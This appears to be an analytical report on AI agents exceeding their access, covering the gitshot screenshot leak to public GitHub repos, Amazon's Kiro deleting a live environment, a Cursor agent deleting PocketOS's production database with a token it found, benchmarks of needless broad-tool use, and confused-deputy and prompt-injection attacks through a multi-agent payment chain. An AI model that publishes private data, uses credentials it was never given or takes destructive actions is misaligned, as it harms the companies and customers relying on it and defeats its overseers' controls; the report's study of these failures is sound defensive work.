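Glow counts more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organizations. It doesn't name the organizations, but says they include a frontier AI lab and one of the world's largest technology companies. Some reports give a more exact number of organizations. The page title of Corvin (2026) is *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, though the article's headline uses "300+". Glow's page also gives two figures for the number of repositories, more than 900 in the text and more than 1,000 in the page description.

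These discrepancies matter less than the lack of a published method. Heaton (2026) points out in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that Glow sells software that controls what agents can do, and that it has not explained how it found or counted the images. Heaton also reports that The Hacker News, a security news site, separately found about 130 public repositories created by a tool called gitshot. That finding supports Glow's account of how the leak worked and fits its figure of over 100 accounts leaking through this tool, but it does not confirm the totals.

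Around a third of the affected organizations had developers running gitshot. On first use, the tool creates a public repository named "gitshot-images" under the user's account, as vipulgupta2048 explains in *gitshot*, the tool's documentation. The documentation warns users not to upload internal dashboards or private data this way. It also offers the tool as a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Once a developer installs the skill, asking the agent to attach a screenshot to a pull request is enough to trigger it.

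The documentation offers gitshot to people as well as agents, so agents may not have leaked everything in the count. Glow says that agents found and used the tool at "several large organizations". At others, a developer may have installed it, overlooked the warning and used it directly, or told an agent to use it. Glow does not give the share of images that an agent published on its own initiative.

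Glow's headline figure also doesn't separate images of a customer's billing records from images of a recoloured button. The sensitive share of exposed material can be small. In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security firm Red Access says it found 380,000 publicly accessible assets that people had built with AI app builders and similar services. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. The share is probably higher for Glow's images, since it counted only those it considered internal, but its total doesn't measure the harm.

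Some individual examples are serious regardless of the totals. At a financial services firm, screenshots showed the internal treasury console used to move the firm's money and a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. Two screen recordings were walkthroughs of the console.

### What the agent's explanation shows

To reproduce the behaviour, Glow gave Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, a private repository containing a version of Minesweeper. The developer in the test asked for a different header colour and wanted to see the result. The agent could not attach pictures to the private pull request, so it created a public repository called "pr-assets" and put two screenshots there.

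Glow published a passage in which the agent explains this step. The agent wrote that the project was private and that GitHub fetches images in pull request descriptions anonymously, so an image stored in a private repository would appear broken to reviewers. It concluded that the images had to be hosted elsewhere and wrote, "so I created a new public repo".

The agent therefore chose a public repository deliberately, because anyone could read it, including GitHub's anonymous image fetcher. In the passage, the agent never asks whether everyone else should be able to see the pictures too. This is consistent with Glow's conclusion that the agents did not consider the security implications.

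Two features of the test weaken it as evidence about the real cases. The task required the private repository to contain "nothing but index.html", the file with the game in it, which ruled out storing the pictures beside the code and pushed the agent towards an outside host. The pictures also showed a harmless game, so publishing them hurt nobody. A model might be more careful with pictures of customer records, though the manufacturer's case suggests that this care is not reliable.

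The passage is also in the past tense, so it explains a step already taken, and a model's explanation of its own action can leave out things that influenced it. Glow calls the reasoning representative of agents at many affected organizations, but outsiders can't check this without the records of the sessions, and they can see only the images those sessions published.

The agent called a public repository "the only way" to meet both requirements, which was wrong if the test took place after the spring of 2026. *gh-image* (2026), an add-on for gh published in March, copies the upload method of GitHub's website, so images for a private repository stay private. In August, *How to programmatically upload attachments to GitHub Issues, Pull Requests, and Comments* (Sheldon, 2026) described an undocumented GitHub address that accepts images from a program with an ordinary login token. Sheldon learned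 of the address from a skill that the software company Intercom shared, and used Claude to upload a picture through the address.

The agent didn't need either route. Both were unofficial, and an agent might have had good reason to avoid an undocumented one. It could have left the pictures on the laptop and told the developer to drag them into the pull request. That would have taken the developer perhaps a minute, and the agent would have had to report part of the task as unfinished.

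### How one workaround became standard practice

At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing review screenshots in early July. Glow reports that within a week, over a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development ticket. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and screen recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. If Glow included these in its total, the company accounts for roughly one in thirteen of the images.

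The first agent to publish chose to do so to get around an obstacle. Agents that later loaded the skill had written instructions for attaching pictures, so most of the uploads required no new decision about where the pictures should go. A more cautious model might not have helped much at that stage, because an instruction in a company's shared files looks company-approved.

According to Glow, the agents wrote the skill, but it is unknown whether anyone at the vendor approved it. An engineer may have read it and seen only a convenient fix, or nobody may have read it. Companies usually have a second person review code changes, and a file that directs a dozen agents deserves at least as much attention. A reviewer would have had to notice one word, "public", in an otherwise routine set of steps.

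### Two parties had to agree

Publishing the screenshots required consent from both the developer and the employer. The developer could decide what happened in a personal GitHub account, including whether to create a public repository there. The employer could decide whether to publish pictures of its unreleased product or internal screens. If a picture showed a customer's records, the employer's contract with that customer might also restrict that decision.

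GitHub's software checks for only the first kind of consent. It accepts a new repository from anyone with a valid login for the account, and it cannot detect that a picture shows another company's billing system. The billing system controls who may view a record, but a screenshot of that record is an ordinary image file with no list of permitted readers, so software that handles the upload cannot work out S and compare it with D.

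An approval gate that asks the developer has the same gap. Some developers may have approved the command that created the repository, but the release was still a leak, because a developer usually has no authority to release the employer's data.

Heaton recommends that a person approve every step that makes something public, such as creating a public repository or pushing code to a personal account, and that companies enforce this in the agent's permissions and in their GitHub settings. The GitHub settings can protect what the company administers, but 93% of the cases were in employees' own accounts. For those, the company has to enforce the rule on the laptop where the agent runs. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Glow's advice that a company's security team, not each developer, should control how agents are configured.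 Glow would profit if companies followed this advice, but it does give the decision to the company, which owns the data.

If a company blocked only public repositories, the agent could still publish the picture. According to vipulgupta2048, if gitshot finds no GitHub login, it uploads the picture to catbox.moe, a free hosting site that requires no account. To stop that upload, a company has to restrict which outside sites the agent can reach.

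### Did the agents disobey anyone?

Heaton argues that the agent "broke no rule it had been given". It had instructions to show reviewers the result and permission to create repositories, and it used that permission to carry out the instructions. The Minesweeper test supports this reading, because the agent met both stated requirements and explained how.

A repository's private setting could be read as an instruction, since somebody chose it to keep outsiders from seeing the project, and the agent in the test mentioned it. A human contractor who put a client's internal screens on a public website would be to blame even if nobody had forbidden it, but the fault would be carelessness rather than defiance, because the client had set no explicit limit.

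The gitshot cases come closer to defiance, because the tool's documentation warns against uploading internal dashboards. An agent that read the warning and uploaded one anyway ignored relevant information, but it did not disobey the developer or the employer, because the warning came from the tool's author, who has no authority over either. Some of the companies may also have had written rules against public uploads by their agents. An agent that broke such a rule would have disobeyed, but no published account describes this happening.

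On the available facts the uploads were unapproved, like the forum post at Meta, because nobody entitled to release the data had agreed.

Heaton goes further and says an agent will use any permission it has to reach its goal. PixelLeak can't establish that, because Glow looked for published images and so found only agents that had published them. An agent that stopped and asked the developer to upload the picture left nothing for Glow to find. Nobody knows how many did so, so the count of leaks doesn't show how often agents leak.

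### How GitHub and others responded

GitHub closed the gap in its tool before Glow published its findings. Version 2.99.0 of gh, released on 1 September 2026, has an "--attach" option that uploads a picture or video directly into a pull request, issue or comment. GitHub (2026) presents the option as a convenience that lets coding agents "show a result rather than describe it", and does not mention leaks. Glow began notifying affected organizations on 9 September and published on 29 September. According to the gitshot documentation, users had been asking for such a feature since 2020.

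With the new option, an agent no longer needs an outside host, and a picture attached to a private pull request is visible to the same people as the repository. But the option requires an updated gh and is not available on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. An agent that still loads an old skill may keep publishing as before. Pictures already online stay there until somebody deletes them, and Heaton advises companies to assume that others have copied them. If the repository belongs to a former employee, the company has to ask that person to remove it.

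Anthropic, whose model Glow tested, and the affected companies have said little. Heaton's account, published three weeks after Glow's, contains no statement from any of them. Glow withheld the companies' names, so none has had to confirm or deny its part.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

A different kind of fault, in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026, also involved confidential company data. Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions using the email and documents a user can open. Companies can label an email as confidential and bar Copilot from processing emails with that label. Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot's chat had summarized such emails anyway when they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder, and attributed this to a code error. It said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorized to see.

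If that is right, the summary went to a user who could already open the emails, so D was still within S. The fault instead broke a rule about which programs may process the text. That rule matters to a company that wants to keep certain material away from AI systems altogether, even when the employee reading the answer is allowed to see all of it.

Microsoft's explanation also doesn't involve any choice by the assistant. Before the language model writes an answer, other software searches the user's mail and selects what to give it. That software should have left out the labelled emails. The model then summarized the text it received, as the user had asked. A more cautious model would not have restored the missing check, but in the Minesweeper test it might have responded to the developer with a question instead of creating a public repository.

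## When an agent inherits more access than its task needs

Excess access is everything the systems let an agent do that its task does not require. If P is the set of permitted actions and N the set of needed ones, the excess E is what remains of P after taking away N:

E = P \ N

Meta's agent only needed to read a forum thread but could also post there, which was a small excess of access. An agent that uses an engineer's role to correct a setting may also be able to delete servers, empty databases and change other people's access, because the role covers the engineer's whole job.

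Excess access causes harm only when its holder uses it, so the risk depends on who holds it and what they tend to do.

### Rights that employees hold and never use

Employees collect access over time because administrators grant it for projects and nobody removes it when the projects end. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* tries to measure how much access goes unused. Oso, which sells software for controlling permissions, and the data security company Cyera analyzed records covering 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of their permissions.

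In this count, a permission is an action on a type of resource, such as editing sales records. So a worker who is allowed to view 500 sales records but opens only one counts as having fully used that permission.

Much of the 96% of permissions that go unused belongs to people who don't use the application at all. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, and the other 96 "never open the system". Active workers used 17% of their permissions. The 83% they left unused is the more relevant figure for an agent that helps someone in an application they already work in. Multiplying 4% by 17% gives less than 1% of permissions used, well below the 4% that the headline figure implies. The difference may arise because active workers hold more permissions than inactive ones, or because a few applications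 see much heavier use than the rest.

A permission unused for 90 days may still be necessary. An accountant closes the books once a year, and an engineer may need to restore a backup only in an emergency. The count also misses some of the excess, because it treats access to one record and access to 500 as the same permission. On a separate measure, workers accessed 9% of the sensitive data available to them.

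Both companies sell products for the problem they describe. Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, by its chief executive Graham Neray, describes a bet on the result, made before anyone had looked at the data. The sample consists of companies that already pay for tools to manage access. Oso thinks they are more careful than average, which would make the figure worse elsewhere, but it has no data on other companies.

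Neray argues that human judgment and slowness kept this idle access fairly harmless. A person who could delete a customer database usually has no reason to, would worry about the consequences, and stops working in the evening. An agent can carry out hundreds of actions per second and has no job to lose. It also lacks the habits that keep an employee to the familiar part of a role. An employee may have forgotten a right they received three years ago, but the software still accepts commands that use it.

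This argument is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because it measured only what employees did. Oso compares them with an agent that reaches 100% of the available records within seconds, but labels that comparison "illustrative".

### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer stopped working in one of the two mainland China regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Customers use the tool to track their AWS spending. The incident became public on 20 February 2026, when the Financial Times published *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), citing four people familiar with the matter. They said the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up the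 application runs on.

Engineers sometimes rebuild an environment instead of repairing it, because a fresh copy removes faults that nobody has found. On a live system, though, customers lose the service until the new copy works.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The fullest comparison of the two accounts is The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which draws on the Financial Times report and on a statement AWS sent to The Decoder:

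| | Sources of the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Kiro's part | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | It was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" |
| Access | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | No second person had to agree, as one normally would | Kiro asks for authorization by default |
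| Effect | An outage of a system that customers use | An "extremely limited event" that prompted no customer inquiries |

The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both sides agree that the permissions were broad, and Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved. Its statements do not address the reported deletion. The two sides disagree about what to blame, and both have a stake in the answer. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, while some of the employees who spoke to the Financial Times had doubts about that push.

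The row on approval concerns two separate checks. Kiro prompts the engineer running it for approval, and another rule requires a colleague to agree to the change. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* merges them, reporting that Kiro itself normally needs approval from two people. Amazon mentions only Kiro's prompt in its defence and has not disclosed whether it was switched on. If it was, the engineer presumably approved the deletion, perhaps without reading closely; otherwise, nobody approved it. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that the prompt was off or that nobody paid attention to it.

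Afterwards AWS trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems customers use. The Stack noted that AWS had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If an agent has its own identity and the engineer who started it counts as its peer, that engineer is the only person who reviews the change. If the agent works under the engineer's identity, someone else must review it.

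### Amazon's statements on other incidents

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon's responses are not entirely consistent. It told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which concedes that something happened. It then published a rebuttal calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Yet in a statement to The Decoder, it described the new safeguards as "following these events", in the plural.

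The first two could be consistent if the second disruption hit only an internal system, since Amazon could then say it did not affect AWS as customers know it. The plural may be a slip. But Amazon has not described the second incident, so outsiders can't tell whether it involved excess access.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out, according to Fortune (2026). An internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents", according to Financial Times reporting cited in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting the note was written for.

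Amazon's public explanation followed the one it gave in February. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon blamed an engineering team's user error, which its systems had let spread further than they should have. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* adds that Amazon traced the problem to an engineer who had acted on inaccurate advice. That would make the incident more like the Meta one than the Kiro one, because a person would have carried out the harmful step.

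The two sides also disagree about the remedy. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that no such requirement exists. It also said AWS was not involved in the retail incidents, so those incidents are not evidence about Kiro or the December outage.

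### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon's case about the December outage comes down to a short argument:

1. The role that the engineer used was misconfigured.
2. Any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption with that role.
3. Therefore the cause was user error and not AI.

Only Amazon can inspect the role, and nobody has contradicted its account of the misconfiguration. Calling this "user error" is harder to justify. AWS told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", but Amazon has not said who configured the role or whether the engineer knew how much access it gave.

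Correcting the role might also have left much of the problem in place. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. By their account, this was normal practice rather than a one-time mistake. Some engineers need permission to delete a production environment. An agent that inherits such an engineer's full role, even a correctly configured one, has far more access than it needs to fix a fault in a cost calculator.

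Amazon is right that any tool could have done the same, because AWS checks whether a role permits a request, not whether the request is wise. But the number of outages depends on how often whoever holds the role chooses a harmful action, as well as on what the role permits. If people or agents carry out n repairs under a role, and each repair has a probability p of including a harmful deletion, the expected number of harmful deletions is n × p. If any tool could have done the same, p is above zero for people as well as for agents, but Amazon's conclusion requires p to be about the same for both.

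Suppose engineers would delete the environment in one of every 10,000 such repairs, and an agent in one of every 100. Either could have caused the outage, but a company that handed the work to agents would have a hundred times as many such outages. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Its argument depends on this claim, but it has not published figures to support it.

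Gizmodo objects that a person could have made the error but didn't. The distinction is right, but one incident is weak evidence of how often engineers would have made the same error. Rebuilding is a known repair, and an engineer with the same role, facing the same fault, might have chosen it too.

Amazon also treats the role and the agent as rival explanations, but an event can have more than one cause. Kiro could delete the environment only because the role allowed it, yet the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had repaired the fault in place or stopped to ask. Amazon has a good reason to fix the role first, since a company can enforce a limit on access more reliably than it can predict a model's choices, but this doesn't show that the agent's choice played no part.

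A misconfigured role that doesn't require a second approval can leave an agent with no safeguard against a destructive change. An engineer with the same role may still ask a colleague before deleting a live environment, because the team works that way and the engineer would have to explain the outage. An agent has no information about this custom unless somebody puts it in the instructions, and even then the agent is bound by it only if software enforces it.

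The Decoder considers it awkward for Amazon that the company added the new safeguards only after an incident it blames on user error. Mandatory peer review is consistent with Amazon's account, because it would catch a person's mistakes as well as an agent's. But adding it implies that the company's controls were partly at fault, not only one engineer.

### How often models use access they don't need

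Several experiments in 2026 gave language models ordinary tasks and more access than the tasks required. They are the best evidence so far on what agents do with excess access, but none tested people on the same tasks, so they can't show whether Amazon's engineers would have done better.

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied access to private data by giving seven models requests in eight areas, such as banking and health care, with six tools available in each. A request for an account balance needs one tool, but a model might also fetch the transaction history and card details. The study divided the number of tools each model called by the smallest number that would have sufficed, so a ratio of 1 means the model called no more tools than necessary. The average ratio ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and the models made about 0.7 unnecessary calls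 per request.

The wording of the request mattered most. Models called almost exactly as many tools as necessary when requests were precise, but 2.7 times as many when requests were vague, even though each request required the same tools however it was worded.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of decisions under uncertainty. Suppose that leaving out a needed tool costs c⁻, calling an unneeded one costs c⁺, and the model estimates a chance θ that the task needs a given tool. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺, and leaving it out has an expected cost of θc⁻. Calling it is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

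θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

If an incomplete answer counts as four times as bad as an unnecessary look at someone's data, the model calls any tool with more than a 20% chance of being needed. More tools pass that threshold when the request is vague. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation that fits the results and don't claim that it describes what happens inside the models. Their standard is also strict, because it counts as excess anything the user's literal words don't require, even though some users would welcome the extra information.

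Models with six tools to choose from made 0.7 unnecessary calls, so they used a little more than they needed but not everything they had. These results do not support the claim in an earlier edition of Oso's report that agents "routinely check and test all available capabilities", which is the strongest version of the worry about unused permissions.

Agents are more likely to use access they don't need when their narrower tools fail. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated cases, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could complete the task. They then made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, that had nothing to do with permissions. Six of the eleven models called a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of cases. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below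 10%.

GPT-5.2 picked a broad tool straight away in only 5 cases. It picked one in 13 more cases after trying one narrow tool, and in another 35 after trying two. A person might reasonably give up on the narrow tools then too, but this pattern means that a test in which every tool works will understate how much access an agent uses when some tools fail.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their needless use of broad tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models. Both became much better at refusing, but the share of cases with needless broad-tool use fell only from 69% to 63% in one and rose from 50% to 61% in the other. This makes sense because the tasks were not harmful. The models had to learn to prefer the narrower of two acceptable tools. When they trained three small models specifically to do this, the rates of needless use fell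 well below those achieved with instructions alone.

Convenience has a similar effect. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a library of skills in which the broader options often required less detailed input. When asked to pick one skill for a request, the models failed between 35.5% and 52.7% of the time, nearly always by choosing one with more power than the request needed. These rates are much higher than the lowest in Yang and colleagues' test, likely in part because *FORTIS* deliberately made the broad options easier to use and left the models to infer the privilege levels. Broad options are often easier to use in real software too, since an administrator's command that covers everything can be shorter than a precise one.

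The closest match to the Kiro incident is a test of coding agents that can delete files and run commands. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 harmless tasks with something nearby that the agent should leave alone. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files and the only copy of a company's production passwords. Three of the four agents tested on this task deleted the passwords.

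Across the 500 tasks, the rate of such actions ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, and the software around the model mattered more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent program that stops to ask before continuing. The measured rates are somewhat too high. A person checked a sample of 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic scoring were acceptable, all of them in one type of task.

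Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating what the agent may touch helps. On a small set of 76 tasks, removing that statement raised the rate in Claude Code by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. When they repeated the comparison with one of those models on the larger and more varied set, the difference shrank to 2.6 points. A clear statement of limits probably helps, but how much depends on the task.

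The large difference between products matters most for Amazon's argument. If the same model with similar access oversteps 25 times as often in one product as in another, then "any developer tool" is too broad a category, because the choice of tool measurably affects how a role is used.

### PocketOS and the token in another file

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and customer records for car rental firms. The case is harder to classify than Amazon's because nobody had given the agent the credential it used.

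Jer Crane, the founder, published an account the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it happened like this:

1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
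3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. The backups that Railway stored with it disappeared as well.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, car rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild reservations from payment histories and emails.

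Railway confirms the central facts. In the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent "found a Railway API token stored locally on the user's machine". News reports are less reliable on how the agent got access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer had given the model access to the production environment, but neither Crane nor Railway says this. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) does not mention the token and says Anthropic operates Cursor, although Anthropic supplied only the model. Readers of either report would not learn how the agent got from a test environment to live data.

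Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they have no scopes and that "every token is effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited rights. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* repeats the claim, calling the token a "root API token". Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers four levels of access and that this token had the broadest, which reaches everything in the user's account. Two narrower levels limit a token to a single workspace or project, and the fourth is OAuth.

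Railway is right that narrower tokens existed. An older copy of its *Public API Reference* distinguished tokens limited to one team from tokens with access to "all your resources". But Crane is right about the lack of limits on actions. According to Railway's *Public API*, the three kinds of token that a user can create in the dashboard differ in what they can reach, and the documentation describes none limited to particular actions, such as changing domains. To manage domains for its live service, PocketOS would have needed a token that reached production. A token confined to that project would have protected the rest of the account, but it might still have allowed someone to delete the database. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest option produced the broadest token.

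The agent had too much access in two ways. The token could do far more than manage domains, and the agent could read a file that its staging task didn't require. Limiting the agent's own login to staging would not have helped, because it got around that limit with a credential it found. On a developer's laptop, the permitted set P includes everything an agent can do with any key it can read.

Whether the agent did this harm with access it was given depends on whether one considers the files or the token. PocketOS had given the agent access to the files on the machine, but had not given it the token for any purpose, let alone for deleting storage. Similarly, an employee who came across a colleague's key and used it to clear out a storeroom could hardly claim that the company had given them access to the storeroom.

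Amazon's argument is even weaker here. As Abdelwahab points out, Railway's systems treated the request like one from any other program, so any program with the token could have deleted the volume. But a deployment script runs commands that somebody wrote in advance, and it does not respond to a failed login by searching other files for a stronger credential, as the agent did. The agent's behaviour resembles what Yang and colleagues found in simulation, where models turned to broader tools after narrower ones failed.

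Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, and news reports emphasized the "confession" it produced. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. It acknowledged that nobody had asked it to delete anything and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane says the quoted rule matches Cursor's documented instructions and the company's own, so the agent probably did have it. The rest of the confession is weaker evidence, as is any model's explanation of its own action. The rule did not strictly cover this case, because deleting a volume is not a git command, but whoever wrote it would surely have wanted it to apply.

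The lasting damage was smaller than the first reports implied. When Crane published the account, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Railway then recovered the full database from copies it keeps elsewhere in case of disaster. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake, but it covered only people who deleted volumes in the dashboard. They had 48 hours to undo a deletion, while one requested by a program took effect at once. That division was sensible when the programs were scripts that did the same thing every time. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announces that the 48-hour delay now applies to both.

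Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through a Railway service that offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens, and writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only if the agent has no other means of access. An agent connected this way could still have found the old token on the laptop and used it directly. The delay is more reliable protection because it applies regardless of which token is used or who sends the request. The agent could still have deleted the volume, but Crane could have restored the database the same afternoon.

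## When an agent uses its access for the wrong person

The agents at Meta, Amazon and PocketOS were working for the people who had started them, even though the results were bad. An agent can also become a confused deputy, meaning it uses its access for someone who has no right to it.

### The compiler and the billing file

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

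Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler to save debugging information in. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used it. To let it save those statistics, Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file.

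A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

Hardy looks for a faulty piece of code and finds none. Customers had good reasons to name files in other directories, so the compiler couldn't refuse all such files. A rule that protected only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code that saved the debugging output was correct when written, but became unsafe when the engineers widened the compiler's permissions.

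The compiler used the customer's authority to save debugging output and its own authority to save statistics, but it had no way to specify which one to use for each file. The engineers first added a command for switching between them, then found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy prefers a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't trick the compiler into writing debugging output there.

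Most AI agents have the weakness Hardy describes. The model chooses which file to open or whom to pay based on text it reads, while a separate credential authorizes the action. Nothing ties that credential to the person who wrote the text.

### Two meanings for agents

Writers on agent security use the term in two senses. In one, a user gets the agent to do something the user isn't allowed to do. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define this with a set R of permitted pairs, each consisting of someone and a resource they may access. An agent is a confused deputy if it accesses a resource for a user when

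(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The employee can't open the human resources database, but the agent can, because it does administrative work there. If the agent answers, the employee gets the salaries through the agent's access.

An agent can use its access for the wrong person only if it has rights that the user lacks. An agent that impersonates the user has no such rights, so the database would refuse any request the user isn't allowed to make. In this respect, impersonation is safer than giving the agent a powerful account of its own. Delegation offers the same protection if the database checks the user's rights as well as the agent's.

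An agent can also serve the wrong person through prompt injection, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats as a variant of the confused deputy. The user may be entitled to everything the agent touches, but an outsider has put instructions in something the agent reads. Impersonation, where the agent acts with the user's permissions, doesn't help here, because the more the agent can do as the user, the more the outsider can gain.

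Siu and colleagues count an outside instruction as an injection only if it leads to an action that doesn't serve the user's task. Without that condition, a recipe's instruction to set the oven to a certain temperature would count as an injection whenever an agent followed it. An email qualifies if it causes an agent to send out customer data when the user asked only for a summary.

Siu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an agent buying ingredients finds an instruction on the recipe page to pay with a particular card. The payment serves the task, but they call it a violation because only the user should choose the card. Their formal definition of a secure action would still allow the payment, since it accepts any outside instruction if the resulting action serves the task. The example is more convincing than the definition, because a task often leaves open choices that the user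 wouldn't want a stranger to make.

### Where the limit on authority disappears

Surapani and colleagues trace an injection through a task that involves two agents:

| Step | What happens | The read-only limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox | In force |
| 2 | The agent reads a message containing text from an untrusted source | In force |
| 3 | The text asks for something else, such as a payment | In force |
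| 4 | The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the limit | Lost |
| 5 | A payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment | Absent |
| 6 | The payment service recognizes the caller but can't tell that a stranger's text led to the request | Absent |

In step 4, the first agent wrongly acts on the stranger's text and hands over the work without passing on the limit. The second mistake is easier to prevent. If someone at the company sets up the login system to give the finance agent a read-only token for this task, the payment fails whatever the first agent requests.

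By step 6, the payment service can't detect the problem because the credential is valid and the request looks like any other. To refuse the request, the service would need a record of what the user originally allowed and where the request came from.

### Why models mistake data for instructions

A language model can treat text in a document as a command, which Hardy's compiler never did with a file name. This can happen because the agent software gives the model the company's instructions, the user's request and the contents of documents as one sequence of text, and the model produces the next step from all of it.

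Older software can often check the form of its input, as when a date field rejects anything that isn't a date. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that no comparable check works reliably for ordinary language. The same sentence may be used to ask a colleague to collect some files or planted to make an agent collect them.

Reddy and Gujral recommend labelling outside text and telling the model to treat it only as information. Developers also train models to give some sources priority over others. Surapani and colleagues accept that this training reduces how many unauthorized actions models propose, but argue that it can't be the only control, because nobody can check how a model will behave with every possible text. Labelling has the same limit, because it depends on the model following the label.

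Even a low failure rate gives a patient outsider a good chance. If a model follows a planted instruction with probability p, and an outsider makes n independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker who makes a thousand attempts, each with a one in a thousand chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Measured success rates have been much higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable. Attacks adapted to the agents' defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. Newer models may resist better, but the analysis does not support relying on the model alone.

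Surapani and colleagues therefore want software outside the model to check each tool call before it runs. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the database or payment service, which usually receives only a credential and a request.

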